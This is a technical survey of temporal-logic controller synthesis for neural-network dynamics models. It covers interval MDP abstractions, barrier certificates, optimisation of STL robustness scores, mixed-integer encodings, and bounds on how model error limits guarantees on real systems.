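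When the controller runs, it finds the cell that contains the current state, updates the automaton and looks up the action in a table. The table does not account for fuel use, comfort or other measures of performance. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) instead uses an abstraction that gives a set of permitted inputs. A second program plans a few steps ahead to pick the permitted input with the best predicted performance, and the temporal-logic guarantee still holds.

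### Splitting the cells

If the gap is too wide, the engineer can make the grid finer, but splitting every cell would waste effort on regions where the answer is already clear. Adams and colleagues give each cell q the score

θ(q) = (p̂(q) − p̌(q)) · Σ (P̂(q′, a, q) − P̌(q′, a, q))

where p̌ and p̂ are the bounds on the satisfaction probability, P̌ and P̂ are the bounds on the transition from q′ to q, and the sum runs over all cells q′ and actions a. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would make the scores negative.) A cell scores high if its own result is uncertain and the transitions into it have wide intervals. The program splits a fixed number of the highest-scoring cells, each along the dimension in which the linear bounds stretch its edges most, and repeats the calculation.

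Suppose the program splits the one-neuron network's cell [0, 1] at 0.5. The neuron is off in the left half and on in the right half, so the network is exactly linear on each and the bounds have no slack. The left half gives predictions in [1.2, 1.45], and its probability interval for the target [1, 2] shrinks from [0.543, 0.683] to [0.601, 0.680]. The right half gives predictions in [1.45, 1.9], which still include both the centre of the target and the far point 1.9, so its interval doesn't change until the program splits it again.

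Splitting a cell can also weaken the lower bound. Suppose the program leaves the starting cell whole and cuts the target at 1.5. The probability of landing in [1, 1.5] is in the interval [0.176, 0.383], and that of landing in [1.5, 2] is in [0.219, 0.383]. Both intervals are correct, but their lower limits add up to only 0.395, whereas the undivided target had a lower limit of 0.543. No single prediction makes both halves that unlikely at once, but the IMDP does not record this, so the adversary can exploit it.

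Gracia and Lahijanian point out that a finer grid can loosen the bounds, so Adams and colleagues' statement that the error decreases monotonically as the cells shrink is too strong. Adams and colleagues also write that the strategy is optimal for an infinitely fine grid. Gracia and Lahijanian show that a common way of building IMDPs, which uses only the sets of states reachable in one step, is not guaranteed to converge to the right answer. Methods with additive Gaussian noise and the tightest possible transition bounds do converge. The bounds of Adams and colleagues are looser, but they use the Gaussian density, so their method should also converge as long as each enclosure shrinks to a point along with its cell.

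A different kind of abstraction avoids the problem with split targets. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, divide the possible noise values into regions whose probabilities are known. For each noise region c, the program lists the cells in which the next state can land, and the adversary picks the worst cell on each list. The worst-case value of an action is then

Σ P(c) · min p(s′)

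with the sum over noise regions and the minimum over the cells on the list for c. In one of their examples there are five noise regions with probability 1/5 each, and one of them always sends the system into one of two particular cells. An IMDP nevertheless allows the adversary to give both cells probability 0. The new model, a set-valued MDP, does not.

They prove that, for the same division of states and noise, the method's bounds are at least as tight as those of an IMDP. In their tests, synthesis was up to ten times faster when the state grid was fine and the noise regions were coarse, but in higher dimensions the lists overlap more and take more memory and time. Their case studies have known equations and two to four state variables. However, the method needs only an outer bound on where the next state can land, which linear bounds on a network provide.

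### Three experiments and one theorem

Adams and colleagues tested their method on three systems, using a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory.

| System | Task | Network for each action | Actions | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D nonlinear system | avoid O, visit D1 and D2 | 3 layers of 20 | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3-D car | avoid O, reach D | 4 layers of 50 | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
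| 5-D system | avoid O, reach D | 5 layers of 100 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The tasks follow the text of the paper; its summary table assigns the formulas differently.

In the car experiment, the program started with a very coarse grid and split cells mostly in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle. A uniform grid with cells as small as the smallest of these would have needed about five times as many cells. In the 5-D experiment, building the abstraction took an hour and a half of the two-hour total.

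The five-dimensional experiment took only two hours mostly because its region is small. The computation a grid requires still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Samari and colleagues also state. The noise in this experiment has a standard deviation of 0.22. The region is 18 standard deviations wide in two dimensions but only 3.6 in the other three, so about 14,700 cubes with sides of one standard deviation fill it, which is close to the number of cells in the final abstraction. If the region were 18 standard deviations wide in all five dimensions, the same resolution would take about 1.8 million cells. Large noise also makes synthesis easier because it blurs differences between neighbouring states, which allows larger cells.

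The figures in the paper show simulated paths on top of maps of the proven probabilities. The paper doesn't specify whether these paths come from the networks or from the systems that produced the data, and it gives no success rate over repeated runs of either. A test on the original systems should have been possible, since the datasets come from models in the literature, but the paper only remarks that the map for the 2-D task resembles an earlier result for the system behind the data. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) did test their controllers, with 1,000 simulated runs from each of 100 starting states, and the success rates agreed with the bounds. They simulated the same equations they had used to build the abstraction, so this test checks the abstraction and the code. The networks would also need to be compared with the systems they imitate.

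The correctness theorem of Adams and colleagues guarantees the lower and upper bounds for this process:

x(k+1) = f̂ₐ(x(k)) + v(k)

where f̂ₐ is the trained network for the chosen action a, and v(k) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and a fixed covariance. Neither the dataset nor the system that produced it appears in the theorem. The theorem would hold just as well for networks with random weights.

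### Barrier certificates

Another way to prove something about a network model is to find a function that acts as a fence around the unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with four properties:

- B(x) is at least 0 everywhere.
- B(x) is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- B(x) is at most η at every starting state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β.

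The expected value of B starts at η or less and rises by at most β per step. Since B is never negative, it can reach 1 within N steps with probability at most η + βN. The system therefore stays safe for N steps with probability at least

1 − (η + βN)

Nobody has to follow the system through time to get this bound, because all four properties concern single states or single steps.

How tight the bound is depends on the choice of B. Take the model x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + v(k), where the noise v(k) has standard deviation 0.1, the safe states lie between −1 and 1, and the system starts within 0.1 of zero. The state almost never leaves the safe set. With B(x) = x², the expected next value of B is 0.25x² + 0.01, so β = 0.01 and η = 0.01, and the bound for ten steps is 0.89. With B(x) = x⁴, η falls to 0.0001 and β to 0.00036, and the bound rises to 0.996.

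Mazouz and colleagues search for degree-four polynomials that satisfy the barrier certificate conditions for a network. They express each condition by requiring a polynomial to be a sum of squares, which a standard convex solver can handle. A network isn't a polynomial, so they divide the safe set into regions and bound the network between linear functions on each one, as in the abstraction method. For network models, barrier certificates therefore only partly avoid discretising the state space, although Samari and colleagues present them as a way to do so. The program still needs the regions, but not the transition probabilities between all pairs of them.

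If the proven probability is below 0.95, the method adds a correcting input to the model, whose effect on the state the engineer must know or be able to bound. The input steers the state towards the lowest point of B, and only in regions where B could otherwise rise too much. For a two-layer pendulum network, all the regions needed correction when there were 120 of them, but only 24% did when there were 480. Some of the results with linear bounds were:

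| Model | Dimensions | Network | Regions | Proven safety | With correction | Time for the first proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 layers of 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 0.951 | 6 minutes |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 2 layers of 128 | 3,840 | 0.331 | 0.997 | 225 minutes |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 layer of 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 0.951 | 171 minutes |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 1 layer of 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 0.951 | 26 minutes |

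The figures before correction are weaker than they look. The paper gives β = 0.458 for the pendulum in the table, so the bound over two steps would be at most 0.084, even with η = 0. The printed 0.492 can therefore only refer to a single step. The correction reduces β to 0.000001 in all these cases, so the corrected figures would fall by only 0.001 over 1,000 steps.

Staying safe is also a simpler task than avoiding an obstacle and then reaching a destination. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, extend barriers to LTLf formulas for systems with known equations. They build an automaton for the negated formula, so its accepting runs are the violations. They break each violation into a chain of moves from one labelled region to the next and use a barrier to bound the probability of each move. Combining these bounds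 gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and subtracting it from 1 gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

This works well for formulas that forbid entering certain regions in a certain order. It does not help with "eventually reach D", because a run can violate that formula by staying where it is, which leaves no move for a barrier to bound. Jagtap and colleagues note that a certificate may not exist, and that if one does, no algorithm is guaranteed to find it. A failed search therefore does not show whether the system is safe.

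### Scale and tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer barrier methods are closer to grid-based abstraction. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox that can search for polynomial barriers or for piecewise constant ones, which assign a single number to each cell. On systems whose dynamics are bounded between linear functions, the piecewise constant barriers were up to 100 times faster to compute than the polynomial ones. They also gave useful bounds for a four-dimensional vehicle model on which the polynomials failed. But to compute them, the toolbox needs lower and upper transition probabilities between cells, just as an IMDP does. Its benchmarks have one to six dimensions and a horizon of ten steps. The six-dimensional benchmark is a linear quadrotor model, and the only learned network is a two-dimensional pendulum model.

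*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) computes a piecewise barrier and a safe controller together by linear programming. It also handles non-additive noise, which the toolbox cannot do yet, but it leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a neural network as the barrier to avoid the limits of low-degree polynomials. It checks that this barrier network satisfies the four conditions by propagating bounds through it.

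Tools for bounding networks have become more general. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), current software can compute linear bounds for programs that mix ReLU and sigmoid neurons with trigonometric and other functions from physics. An engineer who combines known equations with a small network can therefore bound the two together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for control engineers on one of the leading verifiers. For the synthesis step, the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl runs worst-case value iteration on graphics processors.

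The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. A robot arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint, so dividing each variable's range into ten intervals would make 10¹⁴ cells. Splitting only the important cells saves a factor of five in the car experiment, but the arm would need a factor of billions. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) tries to handle larger systems by exploiting structure in the abstraction.

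For systems small enough for a grid, an engineer can also leave out the network. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds an IMDP directly from noisy recorded transitions. The IMDP's probability intervals cover the real system with a confidence that the engineer chooses in advance, so the guarantee applies to the system itself rather than to a model of it. The engineer must supply a correct upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the next state can change as the current state changes.

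## Synthesis by optimising the robustness score

A grid gives an answer for every state in a region, so the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. An engineer can avoid the grid by working with one trajectory at a time. A program runs the learned model forward from a starting state under a sequence of inputs, computes the STL score of the predicted trajectory, and changes the inputs to raise the score. Each evaluation takes one pass through the network per time step, so an arm with 14 state variables needs little more computation than a car with three. But the calculation covers only the trajectories the program has tried.

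### Replanning at every step

Kapoor and colleagues search for inputs while the system runs, using model predictive control. At every step, their program reads the current state and finds the sequence of H inputs whose predicted trajectory has the highest score. It applies only the first input, then repeats the search from the new state. Because each prediction starts from a measured state, model errors accumulate over at most H steps.

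The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser. It draws many input sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. It needs no derivatives, so it works with the exact STL score and with any network. Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks and averaged the results over 30 runs:

| Task | Formula | Steps ahead (H) | Sequences tried per step | Average score | Highest possible |
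|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | always: cart within 0.1 of the centre, pole within 12° of vertical | 10 | – | close to the maximum | 0.1 |
| Mountain car | eventually: position above 0.4 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.047 | – |
| Robot arm | eventually: within 0.1 of the goal in each coordinate | 10 | 3,500 | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| Cruise control | eventually always: gap between 15 and 50 | 2 | 3,500 | 7.68 | 17.5 |
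| Parking | eventually: within 0.02 of the spot in each coordinate | 5 | 25 | 0.017 | 0.02 |

The arm reached its goal in every run, and the pole stayed up for all 200 steps of the standard test. In the mountain-car task, a car has to climb from the bottom of a valley to the top of the hill on its right. The task is conventionally solved when the average reward is at least 90. The paper counts it as solved, although its table gives 89.06. The cruise-control score varied most, with a spread of 5.47, because the car in front speeds up and brakes erratically.

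The choice of H matters more than is apparent from the table. The mountain car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car first has to back up the opposite slope. With a short horizon, the highest-scoring plan would push right and get stuck, so this task needs 50 steps. In cruise control, the horizon is only two steps. On a finite prediction, "eventually always" depends only on the last state, so each time the program is solved, it optimises only for a good gap two steps ahead.

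Replanning also restarts the formula at every step. If the task is to visit D1 and D2, a program that scores only the future has no record that the robot has already been to D1. Restarting the formula also resets its deadlines. Suppose a robot is three steps from D and has to reach it within ten. Leaving now and waiting seven steps before leaving have the same score, so the program may choose to wait. If it then replans with a fresh ten-step deadline, it can choose to wait again, and the robot may never leave even though every plan has a positive score. The tasks of Kapoor and colleagues have a single goal or condition and no deadlines, so restarting the formula does no harm there.

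### Training a policy through the model and the formula

Liu and colleagues optimise in advance and store the result in a policy, a neural network that computes the next input. Their policy is a recurrent network, whose memory serves the same purpose as the automaton's state in controllers built from a finite abstraction. They also considered a memoryless policy with the history added to its state, but this makes the state space too large for long tasks and works only for some STL formulas.

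Each training cycle updates the model with fresh data from the real system and then improves the policy. For the policy, the program repeats two steps until the improvement stops:

1. It draws 200 new starting states and runs the policy and the model together from each of them, for the full length of the task. It then averages the 200 scores.
2. It computes how the average would change with each weight in the policy and adjusts the weights to raise it.

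Step 2 works because every part of the calculation has a derivative. The score depends on the predicted states, each predicted state depends on the previous state and input, and each input depends on the policy's weights. Standard software for training neural networks can apply the chain rule backwards from the score to the weights.

The model uses dropout, so each of the 200 predictions in step 1 runs with a different random set of nodes switched off. In effect, the program trains the policy on 200 slightly different models, and a policy that succeeds only because of a quirk in one of them gets a low average score.

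The safety filter acts when the policy runs on the real system. For each safety requirement, the engineer supplies a function b that is at least 0 at safe states, such as the gripper's height above the table. The filter then chooses the input closest to the policy's for which the model predicts

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(present state) + λσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error in b, which the filter estimates from the spread of the dropout predictions. In the simulation, α was 0.8 and λ was 3. If the gripper is 10 cm above the table, the model must predict a height of at least 2 cm plus three standard deviations after the next step.

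Liu and colleagues give three reasons why the filter improves safety but cannot guarantee it. The model's estimates can be biased. The filter calculates σ with a linear approximation and uses the policy's original input rather than the one it finally applies. The real error can also exceed λσ. They add that the filter can make a run fail its task because it changes the policy's chosen inputs.

They tested the method on a simulated Baxter robot arm. The arm had to hold its gripper in a pick-up region for half a second during the first three seconds, then do the same in a drop-off region during the next three. Throughout, it had to keep the gripper within 30° of vertical and avoid an obstacle, the table and its own body. The policy set the torques of seven joints directly. After each cycle, they ran the same policy from 100 random starting states, with and without the filter:

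| Cycle | Success, with filter | Unsafe, with filter | Average score, with filter | Success, no filter | Unsafe, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | −0.481 | 0% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | −0.097 | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0% | −0.024 | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 83% | 0% | 0.017 | 87% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.040 | 100% | 0% |

The average robustness score improved well before the success rate did, rising from −0.481 to −0.097 between the first two cycles while the success rate rose only from 0 to 2%. At that stage, a pass-or-fail result would have given training almost no signal. The filter improved safety only in the first two cycles, and in the first, a tenth of the runs were unsafe even with it. It lowered the success rate from the second to the fourth cycle.

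Training took 50 minutes and 180 runs of the arm, 100 with random inputs and 20 after each of the first four cycles. Liu and colleagues compare this with a model-free method that needed 2,000 runs for a much easier task.

They also tested the method on three real wheeled robots in a mock fire-fighting task. Two "ambulances" had to reach the fire within 8 seconds and return to the hospital by second 15. A "fire engine" had to stop at a hydrant, reach the fire within 10 seconds and stay there. All three had to keep their distance from one another and remain inside the arena. After four cycles, with 2,372 transitions recorded over 13 minutes of driving, the robots completed the task in all 20 test runs, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

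### Smooth scores

The exact score is awkward for gradient methods because it is built from minima and maxima. If the task is "x always stays at or below 5" and the predicted values are 1, 2 and 4.9, only the last value affects the score. The gradient ignores the others, and it jumps whenever a different value becomes the critical one. Many programs therefore replace the maximum of m values z₁, …, zₘ with a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

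(1/β) · log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₘ))

The minimum has a matching formula. A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but the gradient more abrupt.

Log-sum-exp always exceeds the true maximum, by as much as log(m)/β when all the values are equal. For example, a signal that stays at 1.95 violates the task "x reaches 2 within two steps" with a score of −0.05. With β = 10, smoothing over the three equal values adds log(3)/10 ≈ 0.11, so the smooth score is +0.06. An optimiser that treats any positive score as a success would accept this signal.

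In *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) call a smooth score sound if it is positive only when the exact score is positive. The basic log-sum-exp score is sound only in the limit as β goes to infinity.

*SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu et al., 2026) shows how an optimiser can exploit the gap between the smooth score and the exact one. A simulated wheeled robot must stay out of a red disk until it reaches a green one within a set time window. On one trajectory, the robot cuts 0.015 m into the red disk before the window opens, then waits in the green disk for the whole window. The formula allows 21 possible arrival times, and the exact score is the highest value among them. All 21 have the value −0.015, because the violation came before every one of them. Log-sum-exp overestimates the maximum most when all the values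 are equal, and here it gives +0.024. When Damera and colleagues minimised the robot's effort subject to a smooth score of at least 0, the optimiser returned a path that went 0.058 m into the red disk, almost four times as deep. The robot's equations were known exactly, so the model claim was false even without learning error.

The exact score of the final trajectory is quick to compute and would reveal the violation, but the engineer would still need a trajectory that satisfies the specification. One way to make the score sound is to subtract the largest possible excess, log(m)/β, from each smooth maximum. With this correction, the optimiser in the same test kept the robot 0.045 m outside the disk. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, make the score sound by replacing the maximum with a weighted average, which can never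 exceed the maximum. Liu and colleagues also use a score that is differentiable and sound.

A sound score can still have a gradient that guides the optimiser poorly. Log-sum-exp spreads its gradient over all the samples, so a brief violation followed by a long wait receives little of it. Damera and colleagues measured this on a simulated arm that strays into a forbidden zone for a third of a second. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04. Their own score gives zero weight to samples beyond a threshold, and in this test its whole gradient stayed on the violating samples at every task length. On the 40-second task, the optimiser typically found a satisfying trajectory in one or two updates with their score, against 17 to 20 with the sound version of log-sum-exp. But their score underestimates the exact score by more,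 so every plan may fail under it when the task can be satisfied only by a small margin.

Beaudin and colleagues use gradients of the exact robustness score because, in their preliminary experiments, smoothing the score never improved the search and sometimes hindered it.

### Neural predictive control

In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) combine a trained policy with replanning. Their network takes the current state and outputs a sequence of 10 to 25 control inputs. The controller applies the first one, then runs the network again on the new state. This avoids a search at every step, and they report speeds 10 to 100 times faster than conventional planning methods.

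They train the network on 50,000 random starting states, using log-sum-exp with β = 500, which keeps the smoothing error of a single maximum over 26 instants to at most 0.0065. Training aims for a score of 0.5 from every starting state and gives no extra credit for exceeding it, so very good results from some states can't hide failures from others. The 0.5 target also leaves a margin much larger than the smoothing error. On a driving task, β = 1 gave a success rate of 54%, while any value from 100 to 10,000 gave about 96%.

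Meng and Fan add timers to the state so that replanning doesn't reset the time from which a requirement is measured. A requirement to stay at A between seconds 5 and 10 becomes "whenever the timer is between 5 and 10, be at A". The timer keeps running from one plan to the next, so the requirement still applies to the original interval.

The controller also checks the predicted trajectory against the formula before acting. If it predicts a violation, it tries a grid of alternative inputs for the first few steps, uses the network to complete each plan, and picks the one with the highest score. If no plan satisfies the formula, it looks for one that at least meets the safety requirements. In one test, a simulated ship faced obstacles that were larger than those in training and in positions not seen in training. The policy alone was safe in only 6% of cases. Adding this backup search raised safety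 to 100%, and raised the share of trajectory segments that satisfied the whole formula from 54% to 85%.

These results rely on known equations of motion. With a learned model, the check and the backup would use the same predictions as the policy. They could still correct a badly trained policy, but if the model wrongly predicted that the ship would clear an obstacle, neither would catch the error. Meng and Fan compared their controller with two methods that learn the dynamics, and both did worse. They suggest that these methods need careful tuning and that the dynamics are hard to learn with timers and other quantities added to the state.

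### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer programme

CMA-ES and gradient methods can get stuck at a plan better than its neighbours but far from the best. For a ReLU network, the engineer can instead write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A solver can in principle find the best plan or show that no plan satisfies the constraints.

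Suppose a ReLU neuron has output r and an input z that always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Four constraints and a binary variable a describe the neuron exactly:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the constraints leave only r = z, and with a = 0 only r = 0. The formula gets binary variables too. For "x reaches 2 within two steps", the engineer adds a variable bₖ for each instant k from 0 to 2 and requires

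x(k) − 2 ≥ ρ − M·(1 − bₖ), b₀ + b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1

where M is a large constant. Setting bₖ = 1 enforces the inequality at instant k, and bₖ = 0 switches it off. At least one has to be on, so the largest feasible ρ is the exact STL score of the best plan. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, note that such an encoding stays linear if the dynamics and the inequalities in the formula are linear. A ReLU network fits because its constraints are linear once the binary variables are in place. A round obstacle does not, so the engineer has to replace it with a polygon.

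In the worst case, solution time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, which limits the size of the problems a solver can handle. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) uses one binary variable for every neuron at every time step. At that rate, a network with four layers of 50 neurons, the size that Adams and colleagues use for each action of their car, would need 4,000 over 20 steps, plus any for the formula.

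Solvers save time by first letting the binary variables take fractional values, which gives a quick limit on how good any plan can be. This limit is useful only if l and u are tight. When z = 0, the true output is 0, but a fractional value of a allows outputs up to 0.25 with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, and up to 5 with l = −10 and u = 10. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (2019) and *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) both identify this weakness of the encoding.

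Another way to reduce the computation is to shrink the network. In *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gradually remove ReLUs during training or replace them with linear functions. In one test, a network reduced from 576 ReLUs to two still recovered the simple function behind the data. They also used the encoding to plan robot actions for pushing objects, sorting them and shaping a rope. They minimised an objective function instead of using an STL formula, but linear STL constraints would fit into the same programme. Judged by the model's predictions, the exact solver's plans were consistently better than a sampling optimiser's. When they ran the controllers on the task, a moderately reduced network did best, because the solver could optimise over it properly even though it predicted slightly less accurately than the full network.

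A better optimiser is also better at finding places where the model's errors raise the robustness score. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding constraints that keep plans close to the training data.

### What a positive score proves

If the exact score of a predicted trajectory is positive, the model satisfies the formula from that starting state, under those inputs, without noise and at the sampled instants. This proves the claim about the model for that one planned run, and anyone can check it by running the network again. A positive smooth score proves the same only if the smooth score is sound.

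The proof doesn't extend to other starting states. Liu and colleagues maximise an average score, which can be positive even if some runs fail. If 199 trajectories score 0.1 and one scores −1, the average is about 0.09. They state that their policy may not satisfy the formula from every starting state. The proof also doesn't cover the random noise that Adams and colleagues include in their model, since a single noise-free prediction doesn't show how often noise would cause a violation.

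A search with CMA-ES or gradients that finds no positive score may have missed a satisfying plan. But if a solver proves that the mixed-integer programme has no solution with ρ ≥ 0, then no input sequence of that length satisfies the formula on the model. This conclusion requires values of l and u that hold for every possible plan. Liu, Zhou and colleagues estimate these values by running the recorded data through the network, so a solver could wrongly rule out a plan that leaves the range of the data.

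On the real system, the predicted score serves only as a margin against model error, and nothing in the optimisation limits that error.

### From single trajectories to sets of states

Newer work tries to keep the speed of these searches while adding results about whole sets of starting states. Beaudin and colleagues, working with known equations, first use gradient training to adjust the parameters on sampled starting states, storing the states that fail and returning to them often. For the proof, a separate tool then encloses all trajectories from the full set of starting states and checks the enclosure against the formula, including between sampled times.

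This worked for a quadrotor with six unknown parameters, an enzyme model with 14 and a gene network with 18. The search was the less reliable step, since only one of 12 initial guesses for the gene network led to a solution, even with extra training. An engineer could apply the same two steps to a controller for a learned model, but would need an enclosure of the model's trajectories that stays tight over the whole task.

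Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, compute the set of all starting states from which a formula can be satisfied. The exact calculation took 39.5 seconds for one planning task. A network trained on the results of such calculations gave a similar set in 0.038 seconds, excluding the time needed to produce the training data. In 100 simulated trials, every starting state inside the set led to success and every one outside it to failure. The system's motion follows simple known equations without disturbances, and the network does not predict it. The network's set comes without a proof because it is an approximation, though the network is trained to err towards calling a state infeasible.

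Other researchers handle unknown dynamics without predicting the next state. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a robot a library of simple movements. A planner then chains these movements to satisfy an STL formula, using estimates of how long each one takes. The engineer can reuse the library for new formulas and environments. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) gives its planner no information about how the robot moves, so it separately requires that a plan have a positive score and that the real dynamics can execute it.

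*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) reverses the optimisation, using a learned model to search for violations of an STL formula. Its definitions distinguish between trajectories computed from the model and those recorded in experiments on the system under test. A violation found only on the model may be due to model error, so the engineer has to reproduce it on the real system before counting it as a failure.

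## Why a guarantee about the model does not cover the real system

Both kinds of synthesis can produce a correct proof about the learned model. The grid method gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, and optimisation gives a positive score for a planned run. To rely on either result, an engineer has to know how far the real system can depart from the model during the run. A low prediction error is not enough to determine this.

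### A correct proof and a failed run

Suppose a robot has to cross a factory floor to a destination without entering a keep-out zone around a machine. Oil has leaked onto 1% of the floor, next to the zone. No recorded run crossed the oil, so the network predicts normal grip there. Its predictions are exact everywhere else. The shortest path that satisfies the formula on the model passes 0.1 m from the zone, so its STL score is 0.1. That path crosses the oil, where the real robot drifts 0.3 m toward the zone and ends up 0.2 m inside it, so the real score is −0.2.

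The proof is correct, because the robot does stay 0.1 m clear in the model. A finite abstraction of the same network would also certify this path, even with finer cells.

Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem either. The held-out data come from the same recordings, so the error on them is zero. Over the whole floor, including the oil, the root-mean-square error would be √(0.01 × 0.3²) = 0.03 m, less than a third of the margin. With oil on only 0.1% of the floor, it would fall below 0.01 m, and the robot would still enter the zone. No limit on the average error can rule out this failure, because a smaller oil patch lowers the average but does not prevent the failure if the robot's path still crosses the oil.

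*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows that models with nearly the same error can lead to very different success rates. In a simulated grid, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers described the state, but only six affected the task. A model with noise on the six irrelevant numbers had a total error of 0.151, and the agent succeeded in 97% of runs, as often as with an exact model. A model with noise on the relevant numbers too had a total error of 0.152, and the agent succeeded in 37% of runs. Networks trained on data could also have similar average errors and still be systematically wrong about rare events that decided the task.

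### When a score carries over

Suppose the engineer somehow knew that the real and the predicted trajectories never lie more than d apart. As in the theorem of Donzé and Maler, the predicted score would then limit the real one, because minima, maxima and changes of sign cannot enlarge a difference. For two pairs of numbers,

|min(a, b) − min(c, d)| ≤ max(|a − c|, |b − d|)

and the same holds for the maximum. If the predicted values are 0.5 and 0.3 and the real ones are 0.4 and 0.5, the larger of the two differences is 0.2, but the minimum changes only from 0.3 to 0.4.

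Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, applies this rule to one operator after another, from the basic inequalities up to the whole formula. The result is

|real score − predicted score| ≤ L_μ · d

where L_μ is the largest Lipschitz constant among the functions μ in the formula's inequalities. It limits how fast μ can change as the state moves. Renganathan leaves out the "until" operator, but *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) proves that its score is Lipschitz too.

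A predicted score r therefore stays positive on the real system if r > L_μ · d. In the factory, μ is the distance to the zone, so L_μ = 1. The score of 0.1 is enough for a gap of 0.09 m but not for one of 0.3 m. Rewriting x − 2 ≥ 0 as 100(x − 2) ≥ 0 does not help meet this condition, because it multiplies both the score and the Lipschitz constant by 100.

LTLf has no score, but an engineer can get similar protection by enlarging every obstacle and shrinking every destination by d before synthesis.

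### How a one-step error grows

The model error concerns a single step, whereas d concerns the whole run. Let e be a limit on the size of the model error, and let dₖ be the distance between the real state x and the predicted state x̂ after k steps. Both runs start from the same state and receive the same inputs. The difference between their next states, noise aside, splits into two parts:

f(x, u) − f̂(x̂, u) = [f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)] + [f̂(x, u) − f̂(x̂, u)]

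The left bracket is the model error of this step, which is at most e. The right bracket is the gap from earlier steps after it has passed through the network, and it is at most L · dₖ, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. So dₖ₊₁ ≤ L · dₖ + e, and after N steps

d_N ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(N−1)) = e(L^N − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1, the sum is simply eN. With e = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

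| L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 4.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If L = 1.1, a margin of 0.1 covers only seven steps. If L = 0.9, the same margin covers a run of any length, because earlier errors shrink at each step, which keeps the total within the margin. Both results assume the worst case, in which all errors act in the same direction.

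Researchers have published this bound in several forms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives one for random models and a fixed sequence of actions. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the Lipschitz constant of the network, as above, while *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses that of the real system. An engineer can compute an upper limit on the network's constant from its weights, but then e has to hold at the states that the real system reaches, which nobody knows in advance. With the real system's constant, e has to hold only along the predicted path, where the engineer could collect data, but there is no formula for the real system from which to compute that constant.

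### Feedback, lookup tables and disturbances

Most controllers react to the state, so the real and predicted runs soon receive different inputs. If the controller κ is smooth, the bound still holds, but L is now the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, x ↦ f̂(x, κ(x)). Feedback can make this constant smaller. For the model f̂(x, u) = 1.1x + u, replacing a fixed sequence of inputs with the rule u = −0.2x lowers L from 1.1 to 0.9 and the bound after 20 steps from 0.57 to 0.09.

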